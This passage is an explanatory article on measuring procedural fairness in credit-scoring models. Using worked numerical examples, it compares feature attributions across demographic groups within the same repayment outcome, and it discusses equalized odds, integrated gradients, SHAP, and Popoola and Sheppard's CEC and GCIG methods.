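# Comparing a credit model's explanations across groups among people with the same repayment outcome

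## Credit scores, repayment labels and feature attributions

A credit-scoring model uses what a lender knows about a person to estimate how likely that person is to repay a loan. Lenders use such models to decide who gets credit and at what price, and critics have long worried that a model may apply different standards to different demographic groups, such as men and women. One way to check is to calculate how much each piece of information raised or lowered each person's score, then compare the results between groups. This comparison is complicated by the fact that groups can differ in how often they repay. Gideon Popoola and John Sheppard, computer scientists at Montana State University, have proposed comparing repayers only with repayers in the other group, and defaulters only with defaulters. They set out one version of this method in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2025) and another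 in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026).

### From past loans to a lending decision

Before credit scoring, loan officers judged applications by experience, and decisions varied from officer to officer. Most national lenders in the United States had adopted statistical scoring by the 1970s, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007).

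To build a model, a lender starts with loans it has already made and gathers what it knew about each one when the borrower applied. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026) lists income statements, tax information, assets and liabilities, household budgets and the purpose of the loan, to which the lender adds credit bureau records. The lender then labels each loan as repaid or defaulted, and a fitting procedure finds the formula that best predicts those labels from this information.

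The usual formula is still logistic regression, which is simple and easy to justify to regulators, although neural networks and ensembles of decision trees can predict better. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the applicant's inputs, $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the weights and $b$ is a constant. If higher scores mean safer borrowers, the estimated probability of repayment is $1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$. The score $f(x)$ is then the log-odds of repayment, or "logit", which is the logarithm of the probability of repaying divided by the probability of defaulting. Training finds the weights that make the recorded repayments and defaults as probable as possible. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a more complicated function, but it also outputs a single score.

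A lender turns scores into decisions by setting a cut-off and approving everyone at or above it. Each bank sets its cut-off according to how much risk it is willing to take, as described in the FDIC's guidance for US bank examiners, *Scoring and Modeling* (2007). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the example of a lender for whom a loan to a defaulter costs 82/18 times as much as turning away a repayer, or about 4.6 times. This lender expects to profit only from applicants whose probability of repayment is above 82%, so it approves only those applicants. A lender with higher profit margins could use the same model and approve many more people.

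Some models score people who already have a loan rather than applicants. Brunholm and colleagues point out that the German Credit dataset, a common benchmark, describes people when they apply, while the equally common Taiwan dataset describes the behaviour of existing borrowers. A model for applicants can use credit-bureau records of their other debts, but only a model for existing borrowers can also use how they have handled the loan itself.

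### Four things called creditworthiness

Writers on credit models use "creditworthiness" for at least four different things.

The true outcome is whether a person repays or defaults, or would do so if the lender made the loan. It is a yes-or-no fact about one person, and nobody knows it when the person applies.

Repayment risk is the probability that a person with given characteristics defaults. If 100 applicants have identical files and each has a 10% risk, about 10 will default and 90 will repay, so people with the same risk can have different outcomes. Risk also depends on which characteristics the lender can see. *Recovering Posterior Beliefs in Credit Risk* (2026) makes this explicit with a model in which each borrower belongs to a hidden type with a fixed probability of default. Suppose there are two types, with default probabilities of 2% and 20%. A borrower whose file fits both types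 equally well has a risk of 11%, the average of the two. If another document makes the safer type 90% likely, the risk falls to 3.8%, although the borrower has not changed.

The recorded label is the dataset's record of the outcome, and it depends on the chosen definition of default. Brunholm and colleagues, using data from the Danish lender Nykredit, record a default if any of several events happens within 12 months of observing the borrower. The events include falling more than 90 days behind on a material debt, bankruptcy, and a restructuring that costs the lender at least 1% of the loan's present value. *LendNova* (2026), a study of credit-card borrowers, counts accounts that fall 90 days behind within 18 months of opening, and also tracks charge-offs, where the lender writes the debt off as a loss. The definition can change the default rate a great deal. In the 2003 US data that Hardt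 and colleagues use, people with a credit score of 620 had an 18% chance of defaulting on at least one of their accounts over the next 18 to 24 months, but only about a 2% chance of defaulting on any particular new loan.

The last sense is the lender's past approval. Some datasets record only whether an earlier lender approved the applicant. A model trained on those decisions learns to imitate that lender, including any prejudice it had. Rejected applicants have a recorded decision but no repayment history.

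A borrower's default risk, past approval, repayment label and true outcome can differ from one another. Suppose a bank approves a credit card for a woman whose file implies a 10% risk of default. She is 90 days behind in month 15 but has paid everything back by month 20. A label with a 12-month window counts her as a repayer, while one with an 18-month window counts her as a defaulter. Her true outcome is repayment if it is defined by whether the bank eventually got its money.

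These senses are easy to confuse. When defining their notation in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard give loan approval as the example of a positive label. They later write that two people with the same label have "identical ground-truth creditworthiness". That would be right if the label were the true outcome, but it does not hold for an approval. Even two people with the same true outcome may have had different repayment risks.

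### Protected groups and two measures of fairness

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids lenders to discriminate. A 2007 Federal Reserve Board report noted that US law kept race, ethnicity, national origin, sex and, to a limited extent, age out of scoring models. Even when a model omits a protected attribute, correlated inputs may stand in for it. The report also describes two legal concepts that recur in this literature. Disparate treatment means treating similarly situated applicants differently on a prohibited basis. Disparate impact means applying the same practice to everyone when it has a discriminatory effect and lacks a sufficient business justification.

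A group's base rate is the share of its members who default. In the invented example below, the base rate is 20% in group A and 40% in group B, and every applicant's true outcome is known, including those the lender rejected.

| Group | True outcome | People | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repays | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| A | Defaults | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| B | Repays | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| B | Defaults | 40 | 10 | 30 |

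Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the same approval rate in each group. The lender approves 77 of the 100 people in group A and 64 of the 100 in group B, so the model misses statistical parity by 13 percentage points.

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal approval rates among people with the same true outcome. With $\hat{Y}=1$ for approval, $Y$ for the true outcome and $A$ for the group, the condition is

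$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b)$$

for repayers and for defaulters alike. The approval rate among repayers is the true positive rate, and the rate among defaulters is the false positive rate. In the table the lender approves 90% of repayers in both groups (72 of 80 and 54 of 60) and 25% of defaulters in both (5 of 20 and 10 of 40). The model meets equalized odds exactly.

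The two measures can diverge because a group's overall approval rate usually depends on its base rate of default. If $T$ is the true positive rate, $F$ the false positive rate and $d$ the base rate of default, the approval rate is $T(1-d)+Fd$, or $T-d(T-F)$. When $T$ and $F$ are the same for both groups, the approval rates match only if the base rates also match or if $T=F$, in which case the model does not separate repayers from defaulters. Hardt and colleagues use this kind of conflict as an argument against statistical parity. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 80 people in group A and 60 in group B, which would violate statistical parity. They also object that a lender can satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match.

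Published figures for equalized odds are not always on the same scale. Suppose the lender had approved 48 of group B's repayers (80%) and 14 of its defaulters (35%), so that each rate differed from group A's by 10 percentage points. Popoola and Sheppard's 2025 paper reports the larger of the two gaps, which would be 0.10, while their 2026 paper reports the sum, which would be 0.20.

Both measures use only the group, the outcome and the decision. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they do not depend on the inputs or the formula. Two lenders could produce the same table even if one relied on income and the other on years in the same job.

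### Feature attribution

Feature attribution explains a person's score by giving each input a number for how much it moved that score. If higher scores mean safer borrowers, a positive number means the input pushed the score towards approval, and a negative number means it pushed the score towards rejection.

Every attribution needs a baseline, a reference input to compare the person with, because a feature can only move a score relative to some starting point. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) compare this with how people blame a cause by imagining what would have happened without it. For image models, they suggest an all-black picture as the baseline. Credit files have no equally obvious baseline, since an applicant with zero income and zero debt would be rather unusual. A common alternative is the average person in the data.

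Their method, integrated gradients, works by moving in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the applicant $x$, changing all the inputs together. At each point on the way it takes the slope of the score with respect to input $j$, meaning how fast the score changes as that input alone changes. It then averages the slopes and multiplies the average by the distance that the input travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x;x') = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

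The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. In practice, a sum over a few dozen or a few hundred points approximates the integral.

The averaging matters because the slope at the applicant's own position can mislead. Suppose a model's score rises with income up to \$60,000 and is flat above that. For an applicant earning \$90,000, the slope is zero, which would suggest that income played no part, even though it may be the main reason for the high score. Integrated gradients includes the slope below \$60,000, provided the baseline income is below that level.

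The attributions also add up. Their sum equals the applicant's score minus the baseline's score, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j(x;x') = f(x) - f(x')$$

This follows from basic calculus. At each point on the line, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all inputs, of slope times distance. Adding up that rate from start to finish gives the total change in the score.

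In a linear model the slope for input $j$ is the weight $w_j$ everywhere, so the formula shrinks to weight times distance from the baseline:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x;x') = w_j(x_j - x'_j)$$

Suppose a lender uses two inputs, annual income in thousands of dollars and monthly debt payments as a percentage of income, with the score

$$f = 1 + 0.04 \times \text{income} - 0.05 \times \text{debt percentage}$$

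An applicant earns \$70,000 and spends 40% of it on debt. Her score is $1 + 2.8 - 2.0 = 1.8$, an estimated 86% chance of repayment. The baseline is an average applicant who earns \$50,000 and spends 30% on debt, with a score of 1.5, or just under 82%. Income contributes $0.04 \times (70-50) = +0.8$ and debt contributes $-0.05 \times (40-30) = -0.5$. The total is $+0.3$, the difference between the two scores. With the 82% cut-off from earlier, the average applicant narrowly misses out and this one gets the loan, because her higher income raises her score more than her higher debt share lowers it.

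If the baseline is instead a richer person, who earns \$80,000 and spends 45% on debt, the applicant's income contributes $-0.4$ and her debt $+0.25$. Both signs have flipped, though her file, the model and her score are the same. Anyone who compares two groups therefore has to choose the baseline first.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used alternative. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, fills in the applicant's inputs one at a time, and averages each input's effect on the expected prediction over every possible order. In a linear model with independent inputs, each input's attribution is again its weight times its distance from the baseline, which here is the population average.

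The methods can disagree on more complicated models. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that a study should report these along with its results.

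### What "model reasoning" means

Popoola and Sheppard often write about a model's "reasoning". Their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) defines procedural bias as a model using different reasoning processes for different groups solely because of a protected attribute. The "reasoning" they measure is the pattern of attributions, meaning which inputs raised or lowered the score and how strongly.

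Integrated gradients depends only on how scores respond to inputs, so two programs that give the same score for every possible input get the same attributions, even if they were built differently. The attributions therefore do not describe any deliberation inside the model. They also do not describe what makes people repay. The $+0.8$ for income in the example shows how the formula treats income, and it would be the same if income had no effect on repayment.

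Attributions also leave out how a model combines its inputs. Suppose two models each use two inputs, a steady job and collateral (property the lender can take if the loan goes unpaid), coded 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. One model multiplies the inputs, so an applicant needs both to score above 0. The other averages them. For an applicant with both, compared with a baseline of neither, integrated gradients gives one half to each input under either model. But an applicant with a job and no collateral scores 0 under the multiplying model and 0.5 under the averaging one.

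## Why raw explanation gaps mislead and what comparing within outcomes removes

Suppose an auditor averages a credit model's attributions for debt over all men and over all women, and the men's average is higher. This difference is the raw attribution gap. The gap could arise because the model weighs debt differently for men and women. It could also arise if the model weighs debt the same way for everyone but the men in the data have less debt, which may be why more of them repay.

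To separate these explanations, Popoola and Sheppard compare people within an outcome stratum (all repayers or all defaulters). They argue that any difference left over reflects group-dependent reasoning "rather than legitimate risk differences". With its steps written out, the argument is:

1. A useful model gives repayers and defaulters different attributions on average, because that is how it tells them apart.
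2. If one group repays more often, its overall average includes more repayers. The two groups' averages can then differ even under a common rule, which turns the same inputs into the same score by the same weights for every group.
3. Among people with the same true outcome, both groups have the same distribution of inputs.
4. A common rule gives the same attributions to people with the same inputs, as long as the auditor uses one baseline for everyone.
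5. A common rule therefore produces no attribution gap inside an outcome stratum. A gap there means that the model follows a group-dependent rule, which weighs the same input differently depending on group.

Popoola and Sheppard draw the conclusion from the shared label without step 3. Their method depends less on that step because it also pairs people with similar finances, but a comparison by outcome alone needs it.

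### A worked example

A lender scores people on their debt ratio, the percentage of income that goes on debt payments. In both groups, repayers have a ratio of 30 and defaulters have a ratio of 50. The groups differ only in their repayment rate, which is 90% in group 0 and 70% in group 1. The baseline ratio is 40.

If a lender uses a weight of −0.05 for both groups, each repayer's attribution is −0.05 × (30 − 40) = +0.5 and each defaulter's is −0.5. The average attribution is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 in group 0 and 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2 in group 1. A second lender uses a weight of −0.05 for group 0 but −0.08 for group 1.

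| Rule | People compared | Group 0 | Group 1 | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Everyone | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Common | Repayers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Common | Defaulters | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Group-dependent | Everyone | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Group-dependent | Repayers | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Group-dependent | Defaulters | −0.50 | −0.80 | 0.30 |

The comparison within outcomes correctly ranks the first lender as more even-handed than the second, while the raw gap reverses that order. If the second lender raised group 1's weight to −0.10, the raw gap would disappear, but the gap within each stratum would grow to 0.5.

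Some algebra explains the wrong ranking. Write $m_{y,g}$ for the average attribution of people in group $g$ with outcome $y$, and $P(y\mid g)$ for the share of the group with that outcome. The raw gap is then

$$\sum_y P(y\mid 0)\,(m_{y,0}-m_{y,1})\;+\;\sum_y \big(P(y\mid 0)-P(y\mid 1)\big)\,m_{y,1}$$

The first sum contains the gaps within the strata, and the second contains the difference in repayment rates. For the common rule, the sums are 0 and 0.2. For the group-dependent rule, they are −0.24 and 0.32, which add up to 0.08. The heavier weight helps group 1's repayers and hurts its defaulters. Because the group has more repayers than defaulters, the weight raises its average and hides much of the difference in repayment rates.

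The two stratum gaps under the group-dependent rule have opposite signs, and their simple average is zero. It is therefore safer for an auditor to report each stratum separately or use absolute values.

The raw comparison can rank the two rules correctly. With a baseline of 30, the raw gap would be 0.2 for the common rule and 0.38 for the group-dependent rule. Within the strata, the common rule would still show no gap, and the group-dependent rule would show none among repayers and 0.6 among defaulters. With any baseline, the different weights would produce a gap in at least one stratum, because a person's attribution is zero only when their ratio equals the baseline.

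A recent audit shows how a similar problem can arise in practice. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, studied a model that adds a machine-learning correction to a logistic regression. They calculated how much of each prediction came from the regression, and treated predictions with a share below 70% as opaque. In survey data from four East African countries, opaque predictions were 18 percentage points more common for rural than for urban respondents. They were 32 points more common for people with at most primary education than for those with more schooling. (The data contain no loan outcomes, so the model predicts who has a bank account.)

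The regression's share is $p/(p+|c|)$, where $p$ is its predicted probability and $c$ is the correction. If the correction is 0.05, the share is 91% for a person with $p=0.5$ but 67% for a person with $p=0.1$, whose prediction counts as opaque. A group with fewer likely account holders can therefore have more opaque predictions even if the model applies the same formula to everyone. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio is higher for people with high predicted probabilities, but they compare how often predictions are opaque in each group without holding account ownership fixed.

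### The condition on inputs

Step 3 is a claim about the population rather than the model. It requires that, among people with the same outcome, a person's group gives no further information about their inputs:

$$P(X\mid Y=y, A=0)=P(X\mid Y=y, A=1)\quad\text{for each outcome } y$$

A common rule with a fixed baseline turns each set of inputs into one set of attributions, so if the inputs have the same distribution in both groups, the attributions do too. In a linear model, the average attributions match whenever the average inputs do. In the example, repayers' debt ratios could vary more in one group than in the other, but if both groups averaged 30, the common rule would still show no gap in average attributions.

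Hardt and colleagues describe a population that meets this condition for the feature that matters. That feature, such as an applicant's financial activity, is related to group only through repayment. A second feature, such as the languages spoken at home, reveals the applicant's group but is otherwise unrelated to repayment. In their numerical example, 88% of one group and 12% of the other have the good outcome. The first feature equals the outcome, coded as +1 or −1, plus random noise with the same distribution in both groups. This is essentially the debt example with noise, and a score that uses only the first feature satisfies equalized odds.

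However, it is not the most accurate score. When the inputs only partly predict the outcome, a group's repayment rate adds information. By Bayes' rule, an applicant's log-odds of repayment equal the log-odds of the group's repayment rate plus the evidence from the inputs. With repayment rates of 90% and 70%, the group term is 2.20 for group 0 and 0.85 for group 1. A file that gives an applicant in group 0 an 80% chance of repayment would therefore give one in group 1 only a 51% chance.

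People in different groups with identical files have different repayment risks if the condition holds, the groups have different base rates and the inputs are imperfect. A lender who uses the same rule for every group gives up some accuracy. The most accurate score has to use the group or a proxy for it, and Hardt and colleagues say that such a score seems, in a sense, to be profiling applicants.

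The condition is also hard to meet. If one group is poorer overall, its repayers will often be poorer than the other group's repayers too, and a model that applies the same rule to both groups will then still show an explanation gap among people with the same repayment outcome.

### Equal treatment at equal merit

Economists were comparing people of equal merit long before anyone applied the idea to algorithms. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, said that economic discrimination exists when equal productivity does not earn equal pay. In their model, an employer cannot see a worker's true ability $q$ and sees only a test score, which is ability plus random error. The employer pays what it expects the worker to produce:

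$$\text{pay}=(1-\gamma)\,\alpha+\gamma\times\text{score}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average ability of the worker's group, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of the test. Workers whose true ability is $q$ earn $(1-\gamma)\alpha+\gamma q$ on average. If the groups' average abilities are 100 and 90 and the reliability is 0.5, workers with a true ability of 100 earn an average of 100 in the first group and 95 in the second.

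Aigner and Cain do not count this as discrimination between groups, because each group's average pay matches its average productivity. They also reject defining discrimination as unequal pay at equal test scores, which they find implied in a 1972 paper by the economist Edmund Phelps. Their opening definition compares equally productive workers, but their test for group discrimination compares averages, and the two give different results in this example.

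Test scores in this example depend on ability in the same way in both groups, so the condition on inputs holds. The pay gap at equal ability comes from $\alpha$, which makes the employer's formula depend on group. A gap within strata can therefore correctly detect a group-dependent rule even when the employer is unprejudiced and predicts as accurately as the test allows, but it doesn't establish whether that rule should be called discrimination.

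Equalized odds, from Hardt and colleagues, applies the same kind of comparison to decisions. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, connect the two traditions. They study recommendations to release defendants before trial, and measure discrimination as

$$\Delta=\sum_y P(Y=y)\,\big[P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\text{white})-P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\text{Black})\big]$$

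where $\hat Y=1$ is a recommendation to release. Both races get the same outcome weights, $P(Y=y)$, so a difference in base rates cannot create a gap by itself. Arnold and colleagues relate the measure to equalized odds and to Aigner and Cain's definition. Unlike Aigner and Cain, they do count accurate statistical discrimination. They also point out that $\Delta$ can differ from zero when an algorithm does not use race at all, because its other inputs may be correlated with race.

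Popoola and Sheppard apply this comparison to attributions instead of decisions, and describe their GCIG method as aligning procedural fairness with equalized odds. Equalized odds and $\Delta$ define the gap itself as unfair, whatever produced it. Popoola and Sheppard instead use a gap as evidence of a group-dependent rule, an inference that requires the condition on inputs, which the definitions do not need.

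Comparing within outcomes removes differences in base rates, whatever caused them. Aigner and Cain take workers' schooling and training as given, and call unfairness at that earlier stage "premarket discrimination". The equivalent in lending would be past discrimination that left one group poorer and more likely to default. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) tries to measure such indirect effects in US mortgage data. Its causal analysis puts the direct effect of race on loan denials at 1.9 percentage points and the effect through intermediate factors at 6.1 points. SHAP attributed only 0.8 points to race, and its attributions to credit scores and debt ratios mixed real credit risk with structural inequality. Comparing within outcomes does not separate those two either, because it takes people's outcomes as given.

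The same step has been useful in medicine, where groups differ in disease rates instead of default rates. Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, trained a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from retinal photographs and compared which parts of the image influenced its output across five ethnic groups. The disease was present in 45.5% of images from patients of Indian origin but 16.5% of those from Asian patients, so they repeated the comparison among images with the same severity grade.

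Djoumessi and Berens scored how similar the groups' average maps were, with 1 meaning identical. For one of their two attribution methods, the scores were 0.89 to 0.92 overall, 0.79 to 0.87 within the mildest grade and 0.87 to 0.90 within the next. The maps were therefore less alike after conditioning on grade, especially in the mildest grade. Djoumessi and Berens suggest that early disease is harder to see and so produces more variable maps. Small samples may also have contributed. The lowest score was for Asian patients with the mildest grade, who supplied 321 images. The 15% test set would contain about 48 of these, and the comparison used only those that the model classified correctly.

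### Requiring the same explanations overall

In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) instead want explanations to have the same distribution in every group, without conditioning on outcomes. They call this "equal treatment" and test it by training a second model to guess each person's group from their SHAP attributions. They score the guesses by AUC, the probability that the second model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

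Equal treatment, meaning that the full set of SHAP attributions has the same distribution in both groups, implies statistical parity, meaning that the scores do too. This follows because a person's attributions add up to their score minus the average score. The reverse is not true. In one counterexample, two inputs swap roles between the groups, so the scores have the same distribution but the individual attributions do not. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeat the criterion and the proof.

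The same reasoning applies among people with the same repayment outcome. If attributions against a common baseline have the same distribution in both groups among repayers, and also among defaulters, the model satisfies equalized odds at any shared cut-off. Matching attributions within outcomes is therefore a stricter form of equalized odds, just as equal treatment is a stricter form of statistical parity.

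Mougan and colleagues leave outcomes out for two reasons. They read liberal political philosophy as requiring equal treatment of individuals independently of outcomes, and they say labels for correct outcomes can be "difficult or even impossible to collect". Missing labels are a serious problem in lending, but they do not make an overall gap any easier to interpret.

In the debt example, 90% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 have an attribution of +0.5 under the common rule. The second model could reach an AUC of 0.6, so the common rule would fail the test given enough data. Under the group-dependent rule, the second model could reach an AUC of 1, because attributions of ±0.5 occur only in group 0 and ±0.8 only in group 1. Comparing whole distributions therefore ranks the two rules correctly, unlike comparing averages, but it still classifies the common rule as unequal treatment. The only linear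 rule that would pass ignores debt, and it could not separate repayers from defaulters.

This also weakens Mougan and colleagues' objection that statistical parity can force a model to favour members of one group when the other group has better prospects. Equal treatment rules out some ways of achieving parity, such as through differences in attributions that cancel out, but it still requires parity.

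Popoola and Sheppard's survey also covers both approaches. Of the nine metrics they compare, two hold the label fixed and three do not control for confounding. One of their five axioms, "Distributional Parity", limits the difference between groups' explanations over the whole population. They write that GCIG enforces this axiom, but GCIG compares explanations for a fixed label. When base rates differ, a model can have no gap within outcomes and still violate the axiom, as the common rule does in the debt example.

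### A simulated lender with equal default rates

Raw gaps are also easier to interpret in a population where the groups have the same default rate. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial in SHAP's documentation, simulates such a population of 10,000 loan applicants. Each applicant has four hidden traits: income stability, income amount, spending restraint and consistency. The simulation multiplies these to get a measure of customer quality, and the bottom 40% on that measure default. The model's inputs are four imperfect signals of the traits: job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments.

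In the tutorial's data, true default is independent of sex, so a gap between men and women points to an error in the inputs, the labels or the model. The tutorial then introduces such errors on purpose. Its attributions explain predicted default, so a positive attribution here counts against the applicant.

| Scenario | Change to the simulation | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | No significant gap |
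| B | Women's reported income is too low | Income raises women's predicted risk |
| C | Women's late payments are under-recorded | Late payments lower women's predicted risk |
| D | Women's defaults are under-recorded | No significant gap |
| E | As D, with an added input that correlates with sex | The added input lowers women's predicted risk |
| F | As E, and women's job histories are under-recorded | Two opposite gaps, with no measurable gap in the total score |
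| G | As F, with sex as an input | The added input's gap moves to sex, and the job-history gap stays |

Scenario D has no gap because none of the model's inputs correlates with sex, so the model cannot reproduce the error in the labels. In scenario E, the model can reproduce that error through an added input, a score for purchases from "brand X". Scenario G helps separate the two kinds of error in F. The part of the gap that moves to sex came from the labels, and the part that stays came from job history.

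These readings rely on knowing how the simulation works. The SHAP tutorial warns that in scenario B, attributions alone cannot show whether women's income is under-reported or really lower. The code has a setting for a real difference in income, which would also make women default more often, but none of the seven scenarios uses it.

Comparing within outcomes would not remove the income gap in scenario B. The two sexes have the same default rate, so there is no difference in base rates to remove. The model never receives the applicant's sex and applies the same rule to everyone. But the simulation understates women's income whether they repay or default, so the gap would appear within both outcome groups.

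## How the outcome-stratified comparison is computed

Popoola and Sheppard propose two methods for comparing explanations among people with the same recorded label. Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC) pairs each person with a similar person from the other group and measures how much their attributions differ. Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG) explains the same person twice, once against the average member of each group. Both methods use integrated gradients. A lender can use either method to audit a finished model or as a penalty when training a new one.

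### Finding a match in the other group

An auditor who uses CEC first splits the data into four cells by label and group: repayers in group 0, repayers in group 1, defaulters in group 0 and defaulters in group 1. Averaging the inputs within each cell gives four possible baselines:

$$b_{y,a}=\frac{1}{n_{y,a}}\sum_{i:\;y_i=y,\;a_i=a}x_i$$

Here $y$ is the label, $a$ is the group and $n_{y,a}$ is the number of people in the cell.

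The auditor then chooses the "financial features", $\mathcal{F}$, on which two people have to be similar. For US mortgage data, Popoola and Sheppard use income, debt-to-income ratio, loan amount, loan term, property value and loan-to-value ratio. They leave out census tract, county and ethnicity, which could stand in for race. For the German Credit data, they use seven features, which are credit amount, loan duration, instalment rate, time at the current address, age, number of existing credits and number of dependants. They don't include savings or credit history, which the dataset also records, so two "similar" applicants could have very different savings. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that the choice of features is partly subjective and that a different choice can change both the matches and the scores.

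For a person $x$ in group $a$ with label $y$, the match $\tilde{x}$ is the closest person in the cell with the same label and the opposite group:

$$\tilde{x}=\arg\min_{x'\in\text{cell}(y,\,1-a)}\|x'_{\mathcal F}-x_{\mathcal F}\|$$

The method compares a repayer in group 0 with the most similar repayer in group 1. Popoola and Sheppard call the match a "counterfactual", but it is another real person in the data, not a hypothetical version of the same applicant. Using a real person guarantees a realistic credit record and avoids having to model how group membership affects income or debt. The drawback is that the two people usually differ in several inputs at once.

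Some people have no close counterpart in the other group. For example, if one group is much richer, its richest repayers may resemble nobody in the other. CEC rejects poor matches and reports the distances between pairs and the coverage, which is the share of people with an acceptable match. A stricter limit gives closer pairs but leaves more people out, so the average score describes only the part of the population where the groups overlap. CEC also searches for each person's match separately, so one person can be the match for many others, which is most likely when one group is small.

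In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard warn that matching can also be confounded. Two people who look alike on the chosen features may differ on others that affect repayment.

### One baseline for both people

The next step is to calculate integrated gradients for both people from the same baseline, the average of the first person's cell. Popoola and Sheppard show why with an example of two applicants. One has an income of 60 and comes from a group with an average of 50, and the other has an income of 62 and comes from a group with an average of 55. Under a linear rule, each attribution is the weight on income times the distance between the applicant's income and the baseline. The table shows these distances.

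| Baseline | First applicant | Match | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own group average | 60 − 50 = 10 | 62 − 55 = 7 | 3 |
| First applicant's group average for both | 60 − 50 = 10 | 62 − 50 = 12 | −2 |

With separate baselines, income appears to count more in favor of the applicant who earns less, even though the model gives income the same weight for everyone. If both applicants are compared to the same baseline, their income attributions differ only because their incomes do.

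Popoola and Sheppard generalise this in their Theorem 1. If the slope of the score with respect to input $k$ is roughly constant, a shared baseline $b$ cancels out:

$$\mathrm{IG}_k(x;b)-\mathrm{IG}_k(\tilde{x};b)\approx(x_k-\tilde{x}_k)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\Big|_x$$

Separate baselines add a second term, which Popoola and Sheppard call spurious:

$$(b_k^{1-a}-b_k^{a})\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\Big|_x$$

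In the example, the first term contributes −2 and the second contributes +5, which makes 3.

The underlying principle is older than CEC. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) argue that an attribution explains a prediction in contrast to particular reference inputs. Two attributions that use different references therefore explain different contrasts, and they can differ because of the references rather than the model.

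When group is one of the model's inputs, a shared baseline also shows whether the model penalizes group membership directly. Suppose a model subtracts 0.5 from the score of everyone in group 1. If each person in a matched pair is compared with their own group's baseline, the group input has the same value in the person's data and the baseline, so its attribution is zero for both people and the comparison doesn't show the penalty. If both are compared with group 0's baseline, the group input's attribution is −0.5 for the person from group 1, which shows the penalty.

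The reference also matters for attribution methods that use a whole population instead of a single point. Merrick and Taly describe a model that recommends every man and no woman for a job as a mover, regardless of lifting ability. In their invented data, all the good lifters are men. SHAP's original formulation fills in missing inputs from people who share the known inputs, and for a man who lifts well, it credits sex and lifting ability equally. Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline gives lifting ability no credit, because changing it never changes the model's score.

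CEC's baseline depends on the label as well as the group, which changes what the attributions mean. *Do not explain without context* (2021) gives a toy example in which a linear formula scores an applicant on wages and savings. The applicant's attributions differ depending on whether the comparison is with everyone or only with people who repaid. In CEC, a repayer's attributions describe how they differ from the typical repayer in their group. A positive attribution means an input raises the score above that of a typical repayer, who may already be well above the cut-off for approval.

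A baseline in the middle of the cell can hide a group-dependent rule. In the earlier debt example, people with the same outcome all had the same debt ratio, so each person's ratio would equal their cell's average and all the attributions would be zero. Both lenders would get a CEC score of zero, including the one that used different weights for the two groups. Real data vary more, but a difference in weights still appears only to the extent that people differ from the baseline.

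### What Theorem 1 assumes

The proof of Theorem 1 uses the slope at $x$ for both people. In other words, it assumes that the model responds to the input in the same way for the applicant and the match, which is what an auditor is trying to find out. If a linear model has weight $w_k$ for the first group and $\tilde{w}_k$ for the second, the difference is

$$w_k(x_k-b_k)-\tilde{w}_k(\tilde{x}_k-b_k)=w_k(x_k-\tilde{x}_k)+(w_k-\tilde{w}_k)(\tilde{x}_k-b_k)$$

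The last term still depends on the baseline. Suppose the weight on income is 0.04 for the first applicant and 0.03 for the match. With a baseline of 50, their attributions are 0.40 and 0.36, so the first applicant seems to get more credit for income. With a baseline of 55, the attributions are 0.20 and 0.21, and the order reverses.

The theorem therefore shows that a shared baseline prevents differences in group averages from creating an attribution gap when the same rule applies to every group. If the rule depends on group, the size and even the sign of the gap still depend on which shared baseline the auditor chooses. This conclusion is narrower than the theorem's name for the extra term might suggest.

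The baseline also matters in practice because it depends on which person comes first. If two people are each other's closest match, CEC compares them twice, using each person's cell average as the baseline once. The two comparisons can give different scores, even when the same rule applies to both people.

### The score and the four regimes

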